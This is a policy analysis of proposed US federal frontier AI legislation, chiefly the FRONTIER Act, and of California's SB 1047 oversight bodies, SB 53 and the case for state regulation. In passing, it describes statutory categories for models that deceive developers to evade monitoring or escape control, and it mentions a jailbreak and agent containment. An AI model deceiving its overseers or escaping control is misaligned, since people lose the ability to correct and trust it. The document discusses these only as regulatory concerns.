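| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

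The June draft exempted any company with $50 million or less in annual revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales could have trained a frontier model without any obligations under the draft. The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap by covering every developer past the computing threshold. But a company can move up a tier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent $15 billion on AI and sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier, where it would not have to publish a framework or have an auditor.

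The under secretary can raise all of these thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. This is odd for the computing threshold, given how quickly training methods improve. Raising it exempts models that have become ordinary, but if a dangerous model took only 5 × 10^25 operations to train, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the energy secretary propose a broader or narrower definition, which would take effect only if both chambers approved.

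### What developers would have to do

Every frontier developer would publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer could black out trade secrets and security details, but it would have to send the under secretary a full copy. Nobody would have to approve the report before the release.

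The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

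A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. The June draft allowed 15 days. Some incidents count even if nobody is hurt, including the theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified as loss of control, although the bill does not define that term. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

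Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Within 180 days of the bill's passage, the under secretary must issue minimum requirements for these frameworks. These requirements would fix the problem Bullock found with xAI's "barebones" document in California. Large developers must also send the under secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months unless the two sides agree on another schedule.

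Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework. The auditor needs relevant competence but no license. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* distinguishes this audit from the work of an IVO. A company with a weak framework can pass the audit by following that framework, whereas an IVO judges whether the framework, and everything else the company does about risk, is good enough.

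A developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 percent. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion, so the model passes. If a cheap safeguard would cut the chance to 0.1 percent and the expected loss to $1 billion, the definition would not require it, because the model passes without it. The larger a model's expected benefits, the more risk the test allows, and the people who benefit may not be the ones exposed to the danger. The under secretary could still require the safeguard through a regulation on minimum requirements, and would have good reason to do so.

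At least every six months, the IVO sends its assessment to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

The Justice Department could seek up to $1 million for each violation of these rules, with each day counting as a new violation. State attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports could also sue. The penalty for failing to register is a flat $10,000 a day. Registration resembles a license, since a large developer may not train or run a frontier model without it, but the bill gives the under secretary no grounds for turning a company down.

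The bill penalizes a very large developer for denying access to its IVO or failing to answer a report, but its list of violations does not cover a developer that answers on time and declines the recommended fix. The government could sue if the refusal also broke the minimum requirements for frameworks. Otherwise it would have to wait until the danger was grave enough for an emergency order.

### Emergency orders

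The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order could cover training and internal use as well as release. It could also be narrow, for example letting hospitals keep using a model while closing it to everyone else. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which would stop a developer from relaunching the same system under a new name.

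An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers have no IVO, so their models come to the secretary's attention only if someone at Commerce reads an incident report and passes it on. The secretary may decline to act in either case.

The dates in the following example are invented. The company has had $12 billion in revenue and $20 billion in AI spending over three years, which puts it in the top tier.

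1. July 1, 2027: The FRONTIER Act becomes law. The under secretary has until December 28 to issue the main regulations.
2. July 1, 2028: By this date the company has registered, paid its fee, published a safety framework and hired an auditor for its first yearly audit.
3. October 1, 2028: The under secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. The company has a year to hire one, and does so on the last day.
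4. February 26, 2030: The IVO concludes that a model the company uses only internally gives unpublished help with making a pathogen, that the safeguards do not work, and that the risk is imminent. It has until March 1 to tell the secretary.
5. March 1: The secretary serves a provisional order suspending the model. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary states in writing that there is no time. The order takes effect immediately.
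6. March 11: The company applies for a hearing on the last day allowed. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, by April 10, and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
7. April 10: The secretary upholds the order. It would now lapse in seven days, on April 17, but no provisional order can outlast 45 days, so the limit is April 15.
8. April 15: The secretary issues a final order with written findings. The company can now go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.
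9. July 14: The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the secretary has made a new finding and renewed it.

The two orders last 135 days in total (45 + 90). A developer can shorten the first stage by applying for a hearing quickly. If it applied on March 2, it would have a decision by April 1, and the provisional order would lapse by April 8 unless a final order replaced it. But the secretary can extend the total beyond 135 days by renewing a final order on fresh evidence, any number of times, for up to 90 days each.

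If the company ignored the orders throughout and kept using the model, the civil penalty for one continuing violation would be up to $10 million a day. Over 135 days, that comes to $1.35 billion, about 11 percent of the company's revenue over the previous three years. Several separate violations would cost more. A very rich company might pay that to stay ahead of its rivals, but the Justice Department could also get an injunction without having to prove irreparable harm. Anyone who willfully broke the order, or told others to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

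### Checks on the secretary

Much of the emergency procedure responds to complaints like those Anthropic and others made about the Fable 5 order. The secretary must explain the danger, show the developer the evidence, say what would end the order, and lift it when the danger has passed. Congress gets a copy within three days. Under these rules, Commerce would have had to explain how a jailbreak that Anthropic described as exposing minor, known software flaws threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.

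The weak point of the House bill is its appeal process, because the secretary who issues the provisional order also appoints any hearing officer and decides whether the order was justified. Except for constitutional claims, courts can't review the order until it is final, which could take 45 days. The order stays in force during court review unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anthropic's framework would involve a court sooner, because a temporary restriction would lapse unless a judge upheld it. That would protect developers better, but the House bill would protect the public better if the danger is real and the judge is slow or lacks the expertise to assess it.

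The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed the procedure. Commerce would therefore be unable to repeat the Fable 5 letter if it gave catastrophic risk as the reason. It could still cite a different concern, such as a foreign rival copying the model, and argue that the limit does not apply.

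Reactions to the bill were mostly warm. Bullock, who had urged Congress to reject the June draft, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a statement collected by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, though he added that it still had flaws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers had no avenue for reporting violations. This is slightly too strong, since the bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, report a safety incident confidentially. But the July bill dropped the June draft's section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, so an engineer who reported an incident could lose their job over it.

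### The federal proposals compared

On November 19 Trahan proposed revisions that would create an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. The original bill lets the commerce secretary alone pick the under secretary. Confirmation would let senators question a nominee's competence and ties to the industry, though it could also leave the office without a permanent head for months. The revisions also provide for corrective orders, which would presumably let the office require a specific fix. That would help when a developer answers an IVO but changes nothing.

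| Proposal | Who regulates | Who appoints the head | Power before release | Power to stop a model | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Energy Department | The president, with Senate consent | Compulsory testing; access to code and weights | Developers outside the program cannot deploy | The department's budget |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | CAISI, within Commerce | The commerce secretary | No approval; IVO audits twice a year | None | $300 million |
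| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | A new under secretary of commerce | The commerce secretary | No approval; a public report by release, and IVO assessments | Emergency orders, also covering training and internal use | None set aside; fees cover registration only |
| Senate draft (reported September 2026) | In dispute | Unsettled | The government could block a release | Extent under discussion | Unsettled |
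| Trahan's revisions (November 2026) | Office of AI Security | The president, with Senate consent | As in the July bill, plus any corrective order | Corrective orders and emergency orders | No new sum announced |

The last row assumes that the revisions leave the rest of the July bill unchanged, so its entries on release and funding are provisional.

The June draft is closest to the present arrangement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would write CAISI into law and give it a long list of duties, mostly research, testing and voluntary guidance. CAISI's real regulatory power would come from overseeing the IVOs. Its director would license them, receive their reports and call for extra audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reports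 funding of $300 million. The FRONTIER Act would give its new office more power but includes no appropriation, so Congress would have to fund the office separately.

The Senate draft could turn out stricter than any of the House texts because it includes both a power to block releases and a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophe. A company could challenge a block in federal court. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating the draft with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan reported in September that they had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

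None of these proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still in committee that month. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

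## The state body proposed in SB 1047

SB 1047 proposed three successive oversight bodies in the seven months between its introduction and its passage. The first two were versions of a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have dealt directly with AI developers. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, dropped the Division in August 2024 after critics objected to a new bureaucracy. The legislature passed the bill with a Board of Frontier Models instead, which would have dealt only with another state agency.

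### What developers would have had to do

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, set up a way to shut it down, and publish a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model or using it commercially, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year, have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance, and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

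SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but the bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

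The state attorney general could have enforced the bill's requirements without a new body. But the bill left open which models would be large enough to regulate in a few years, what an auditor had to check, and what reasonable care meant in a field with few settled practices. Wiener first proposed giving these questions to a specialist office.

### A division in the Department of Technology

Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024) on February 7, 2024. The bill placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's own computer projects.

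This version would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out that its model would have a hazardous capability. If it could, it would have sent the Division a certificate explaining why, under penalty of perjury, and been exempt from most of the bill's other duties. If it couldn't, it would have had to take precautions and certify its compliance every year. The Division would have reviewed the yearly certificates, published a summary of its findings, and charged fees to cover its costs. The fees would have gone into a special fund that the Division could spend only after the legislature appropriated the money, so a hostile legislature could have left the Division unstaffed while the state still collected the fees.

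The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) called the Division the "central governmental entity" for overseeing frontier models in California. Most of its many duties were advisory. The Division would have told the attorney general about possible violations, published incident reports without naming the companies, and run confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law. It would also have accredited private auditors, drafted jury instructions for lawsuits over AI disasters, and appointed a committee to advise the governor on when AI might justify declaring a state of emergency.

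The Division's real power was in its guidance. Guidance is normally advice, but the February bill would have legally required any developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities to "implement all covered guidance", including any the Division issued.

Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill required developers to certify a model as safe before training it, even though they could not test it until afterward. The committee replied that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule out the danger in advance. If it couldn't, as the committee expected in most cases, it could still train the model under the bill's precautions. The trade groups also wanted California to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute and warned of a patchwork of state rules. Wiener answered that he doubted Congress and the White House would act together and that no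 state was better placed to act than California.

Some supporters thought the Division was too weak. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, pointed out that developers would be checking their own compliance, and proposed that the Division either audit them or certify independent auditors. The committee agreed that the state might need outside audits and a Division with more resources. The full Senate then passed the bill 32 to 1.

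### A stronger division under a five-member board

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) amended the bill to give the Division two new powers. It could update the computing thresholds that determined which models the bill covered, starting in 2027, and it would accredit the auditors whom every developer would have to use. The committee also removed the exemption for developers who certified in advance that a model was harmless, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

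The committee made the thresholds adjustable because a fixed number could turn out to be too high or too low. In mid-2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. If models above the threshold turned out to be harmless, the Division would waste time on them.

A second threshold, for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), had a worse problem. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became legally responsible for the result. Below that level, the original developer remained responsible, even though a customer could change the model substantially with very little computation. The committee noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65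 million times as many. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety under these conditions.

With these powers, the Division would have decided who fell under the bill and how strictly auditors judged them. The committee did not want to leave those decisions to an office within a department, so it moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency, the Department of Technology's parent, and put it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed three members, subject to Senate confirmation, with one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed one.

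From 2028, a developer could not have released a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division. This was the closest SB 1047 came to licensing. The committee insisted that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime". The Division would not have judged any model itself, but it would have decided which auditors could issue the certificates. The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act have less power in this respect, since a bad report from one does not delay a release.

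The certificate stayed in the bill for about two weeks, until the California Legislature removed both certificates and accreditation in the July 3 text. A developer would instead have hired any auditor that followed best practices, and the Division would have issued guidance on those practices. The Division's safety guidance had also become weaker since February, because developers now only had to "consider" it.

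The Division also could not change the $100 million cost threshold, which the committee left to the legislature. In practice, this meant the Division could exempt models by raising the computing threshold but could hardly add any by lowering it. For example, if 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the Division lowered the computing threshold to 5 × 10^25, a model of that size would cost $50 million to train, so the bill still wouldn't cover it. If the price of computing then halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations would also cost $50 million and would no longer be covered. The bill would cover only models above 2 × 10^26 operations, however low the Division set the computing threshold.

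### The nine-member Board of Frontier Models

Wiener announced the last big set of amendments on August 15. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. The amendments removed the Division because critics feared "excessive institutional overhead". They gave the Government Operations Agency itself what Calvin called the Division's three most important jobs: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors.

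These amendments removed the Division from the bill but kept the Board that would have supervised it, expanding it from five members to nine. The Board was still in the bill when it reached Newsom.

| Seats | Who would fill them | Who would appoint them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A member of the open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | A member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
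| 1 | An expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | An expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | An expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | No qualifications specified | Senate Rules Committee |

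Members could serve for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever appointed them could remove them at any time. The bill also required members to stay free of outside influence and not to take instructions from anyone. These rules conflict, because a governor who can dismiss a member over a vote can influence that member without giving instructions. The governor's five appointees would have formed a majority, and the governor also appoints the secretary who runs the Government Operations Agency. The governor could therefore have controlled both the officials who wrote the rules and most of the people who approved them.

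SB 1047 would also have barred Board members from having a financial interest in any entity the Board regulated. This would have made it hard to fill the industry seat with someone who knew frontier models well, because employees of the leading developers usually own shares in their companies. The most likely candidates would have been people from smaller AI companies, or former employees of the leading developers who had sold their shares.

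The Board's only power was to approve or reject what the agency wrote. The agency had to produce three things by January 1, 2027, and again every year after that:

- Regulations updating the two computing thresholds, one for training and one for fine-tuning.
- Regulations setting binding requirements for audits, including the auditors' independence.
- Guidance on how to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, which developers would have to consider but not necessarily follow.

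None of these could have taken effect without the Board's approval. If the Board had rejected the first update to the thresholds, the 10^26 figure would have stayed in force. The Board could have used this power to bargain with the agency, but it could not write rules itself under the bill.

The audit regulations were the most valuable of the three. They would have let California decide what an audit must cover and how independent an auditor must be, the power that Bullock found missing from the Illinois law. But yearly audits would have become compulsory in January 2026, the same month the Board's members took office and a year before the agency's rules were due, so the first auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow.

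The bill also required the audit rules and the guidance to be consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from NIST and the federal AI Safety Institute. This would have given California access to expertise it lacked, but it would also have made the state partly dependent on the institute, which two years later had stopped publishing its research.

The Board would have had no power to license developers, approve models before release, inspect laboratories or demand documents. Developers would have sent their protocols, audit reports and incident reports to the attorney general rather than to the Board. The Board could not have stopped a model's training or taken it off the market, even if its weapons expert thought the model was dangerous. Neither the Board nor the agency could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. The final bill also dropped the Division's fees and fund, so the Board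 would have depended on the ordinary state budget.

### How the attorney general would have enforced the bill

The attorney general would have had to sue to enforce the bill, and a court would have decided whether the developer had broken it. The civil penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. The court could have imposed it only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety.

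Suppose that a developer used $150 million of computing power to train a model.

- If it skipped a test that its own protocol required and nothing went wrong, it would pay no penalty. The attorney general could ask a court to order it to run the test.
- If the skipped test led to an injury or an imminent public danger, the penalty could reach 0.10 × $150 million = $15 million.
- If a later violation did the same, the penalty could reach 0.30 × $150 million = $45 million.

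Under the July text, the developer could have owed up to $15 million in the first case too. Calvin says the August amendments limited penalties to harm or imminent danger because critics worried about premature enforcement.

These sums are small for the largest developers. A company with $4 billion in yearly revenue takes in $15 million in less than a day and a half. Damages were a bigger threat, because the bill set no limit on the compensation or punitive damages the attorney general could seek. The attorney general could also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Earlier versions of the bill had expressly let courts order a developer to shut down or delete a model, but the final text mentioned only injunctions in general. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury.

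The main question in most cases would have been whether the developer took reasonable care. The bill directed courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A developer with a much thinner protocol than its competitors' would have had a weak defense. But if every developer's protocol was thin, the comparison would have helped all of them, and the agency's guidance would have been one of the few outside standards available.

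Removing the Division also left the attorney general without a technical adviser. The July version of the bill still required the Division to advise on possible violations. The final bill gave that duty to nobody, although the Board would have included experts who could have done the work. The attorney general would have had to hire specialists, or rely on auditors' reports and on employees willing to come forward, whom the bill would have protected from retaliation.

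### Anthropic's objection to a new agency

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It wanted every company that spent more than $100 million on training a model to publish a safety protocol, but it opposed the Division. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. Nobody yet knew which precautions against catastrophe worked best. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.
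2. The Division would have had to set standards anyway, with a "broad yet vague" mandate and no experience of building frontier models.
3. The state could have sued developers for large penalties over those standards even if nobody had been hurt.
4. So a mistaken standard, or one that reflected somebody's political agenda, could have burdened developers without making anyone safer.

Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence. Developers would write their own protocols, and before any disaster the state would mostly check that they published them and told the truth about following them. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Nobody would need to set standards in advance, so the state would not need the Division. The Government Operations Agency's only power would be to raise the thresholds, which would exempt more models over time.

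The first two steps were strong in 2024, when few companies had written a safety protocol. The alternative, liability, is weak because it deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $10 billion loses the same $10 billion whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. A judge or jury would also still have to decide, after the disaster, whether the protocol fell short of best practices, with no more experience of building frontier models than the Division would have had.

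The sponsors responded with amendments that removed the Division and the penalties for harmless violations, as Anthropic had asked, but kept the state's role in setting standards. On paper, the Government Operations Agency could raise or lower the computing thresholds. The amendments also increased the state's power over audits. The agency's audit rules would bind auditors, whereas the July version of the bill would have let the Division issue only guidance, and compulsory audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028.

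Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, still worried about the agency's audit rules and about injunctions before any harm had occurred, but did not mention the Board. He accepted that national security risks might in theory be a federal responsibility, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He also thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew more about what worked. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a federal agency with power to fine developers and restrict their models is therefore more consistent with its 2024 position than it first appears.

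In 2024, Anthropic asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents under SB 1047, but the bill kept the 72-hour deadline. SB 53, passed a year later, allows 15 days unless the threat is imminent (California Legislature, 2025).

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties. But he objected that SB 1047 chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law covering only large models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to a large model answering simple customer questions but might apply none to a small one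 making critical decisions.

The objection about small models is partly right. A model built only to design proteins might help someone make a pathogen and cost far less than $100 million to train. But this is a reason to add a rule for such models, not to exempt large ones. The argument for regulating uses instead of models fits some AI laws better than SB 1047. A state can regulate lending if a model wrongly rejects loan applications, but the developer of a general-purpose model that can help design a weapon may have no way to know which customer will use it for that.

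Newsom disagreed with people who said California had no role in the national security risks of AI, and he did not reject the idea of a state regulator. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. This set him apart from the eight House Democrats who had asked for a veto partly because federal standards weren't ready. But he too wanted better evidence first, such as the federal AI Safety Institute's unfinished guidance and his own agencies' studies of AI threats to infrastructure.

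### Why the bill failed

The Board's design probably had little to do with the veto. Newsom mentioned the Board once, in his summary of the bill, where he described it as a state entity that would oversee the development of large models. That description considerably overstated the Board's powers, and he still did not criticize the Board.

By September, Wiener had already removed the Division, its fees and the penalties for harmless violations. If fear of a powerful state agency had been the main problem, these changes should have made the bill much easier to sign.

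The trade groups' main complaints concerned the bill's scope and the liability it created. In April the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that size was a poor guide to risk and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Newsom made a similar argument five months later. In June the coalition added that the state should regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and that developers should not be held responsible for other people's misuse of their models. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, feared that the bill would entrench the largest developers. Changing the Board's members or powers would not have resolved any of these objections.

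Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, does not believe Newsom's stated reason for the veto. He argues that Newsom would have been more likely to veto the bill if it had also covered smaller models. Newsom had earlier warned that the bill might have a chilling effect on the industry, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that it covered too little. Mowshowitz suggests that the real causes were concern about innovation, industry lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions, or some mixture. He has no direct evidence of Newsom's motives, but his doubt is reasonable, especially since SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects developers partly by computing power. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Board, so its success doesn't prove that the Board was harmless, but it also lacks SB 1047's compulsory audits and its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, which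 mattered more to developers.

Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and the bill's yearly regulations were an attempt at that. They could not have covered the small models he worried about, though, because the statute fixed the cost threshold at $100 million. Wiener could have let the agency lower the threshold with the Board's approval. But the fixed threshold was also the bill's main assurance to start-ups that it would never apply to them, so this change would have addressed Newsom's stated objection while increasing the industry's opposition.

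## The case for state rules, and what states have built since the veto

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California might have to regulate frontier AI alone if Congress did not act. Congress has still passed no law on frontier developers, while California, New York and Illinois each have one. People who want states to keep making the rules point to this record, and they also distrust giving one national office so much power.

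### Congress's record

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, points out in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the internet began. He sees no reason to expect better on AI. State legislators made a similar argument in 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, by Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, argues that nobody was offering a coherent federal law in exchange for the patchwork, and that the alternative to state law was "essentially zero enduring federal AI law." Forty state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban. *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived*, by Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph (2025), quotes their complaint that it offered no replacement,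 "leaving Americans entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI."

States move faster than the federal government. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in the year after the veto. Bullock, who wants a federal regulator, agrees that state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones.

But this argument supports state rules until Congress acts and gives little reason to prefer them afterward. In their letter, Gonzalez and colleagues cite a poll in which 82 percent of voters supported creating a federal agency to regulate AI. Weinberg wants Congress to set a federal floor for existential safety, national security and cross-border harms, which cover most of what the state frontier laws address. Gonzalez and colleagues and Weinberg could all accept a national regulator that left states free to demand more.

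### Many legislatures at work

Weinberg writes that "parallel beats serial" because he thinks independent bodies come up with independent ideas and so cover more ground than a single regulator would. Rotenberg and colleagues use an older phrase for this idea, "laboratories of democracy", and add that communities facing different risks may want different rules.

Members of Congress have already borrowed from the states' experiments. Bullock writes that the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan took some of its disclosure rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. California designed the law to produce evidence. Developers choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government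 bodies are supposed to check it.

The state laws make a flawed experiment, though. A researcher can compare schools in Ohio and Michigan because each state's schools follow only that state's rules. A frontier developer has to follow several states' laws at once while training a single model, so if the model turns out safer, nobody can tell which law made the difference. The laws are also too similar for much of a comparison. Legislatures can still learn from each other how a particular clause holds up when something goes wrong.

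The argument about local needs applies much better to uses of AI such as hiring, lending and policing than to a model that can help build a weapon, which poses the same danger to people in Ohio and Michigan.

### Laws that one administration cannot switch off

A national regulator would be only as reliable as the administration running it. Gonzalez and colleagues warned of a system in which "whatever party has Federal power makes all the rules, all the time." They have some reason to worry, since Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office. No president can revoke SB 53 that way, because it is a state law.

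If any government has a one-in-four chance of being run by people who won't enforce its AI law, a single national regulator fails 25 percent of the time. Three states, if their chances are independent, all fail only about 1.6 percent of the time (0.25³). Since developers release the same model nationwide, one state that enforces its law also protects people in the other 49.

The chances aren't really independent, because the same few companies lobby every legislature and a national election can change several states at once. State governments also give way to industry. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the concessions to the bill's opponents. These changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million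 to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also barred California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, although the state opposes similar preemption by Congress.

California has an unusual reason to listen to AI companies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as based there. A company can threaten to move to Texas over a state rule it dislikes, but it would have to leave the country to escape a federal one.

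So having several states makes a total failure less likely, but each state may set a weaker rule than a determined national regulator would.

### State attorneys general

States also enforce consumer protection laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta issued two advisories in 2025 on how existing law covers companies that develop, sell or use AI. He also told congressional leaders that a technology changing this fast needs the flexibility states can provide. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton settled a case over AI in healthcare in 2024 and announced an investigation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in February 2025. Rotenberg and colleagues contrast the states' enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission's inaction on ChatGPT.

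Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and Altman of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT while marketing it to audiences that included children. By mid-November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The officials bringing these cases come from both parties, which makes the cases harder to dismiss as politics.

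The weakness of this system is that all of these lawsuits came after people were already using the products. A lawyer can use documents and witnesses to show that a company lied to its customers, but needs engineers to judge whether a test environment will contain several hundred AI agents, and that judgment has to be made before the agents get out.

### How California divided the work

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Wiener presented it as a more balanced bill that would "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success," in a statement that the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) quoted. He dropped the idea of a dedicated board and gave the work to three existing bodies:

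- The Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires, receives incident reports. It also receives confidential summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models, normally every three months.
- The attorney general receives whistleblowers' reports and can sue for up to $1 million per violation.
- The Department of Technology recommends each year whether to change which developers the law covers, but only the legislature can make the change.

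These bodies have hardly any power to write rules. The emergency office can write regulations only to let developers meet their reporting duty by following equivalent federal rules. The July 2025 text would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but amendments in September removed that power.

SB 53 also exempts the incident reports from the state's public records law. The emergency office only has to publish an anonymized yearly summary, the first due by January 1, 2027. This protects trade secrets and may make developers more candid, but outsiders cannot check whether the office follows up on the reports.

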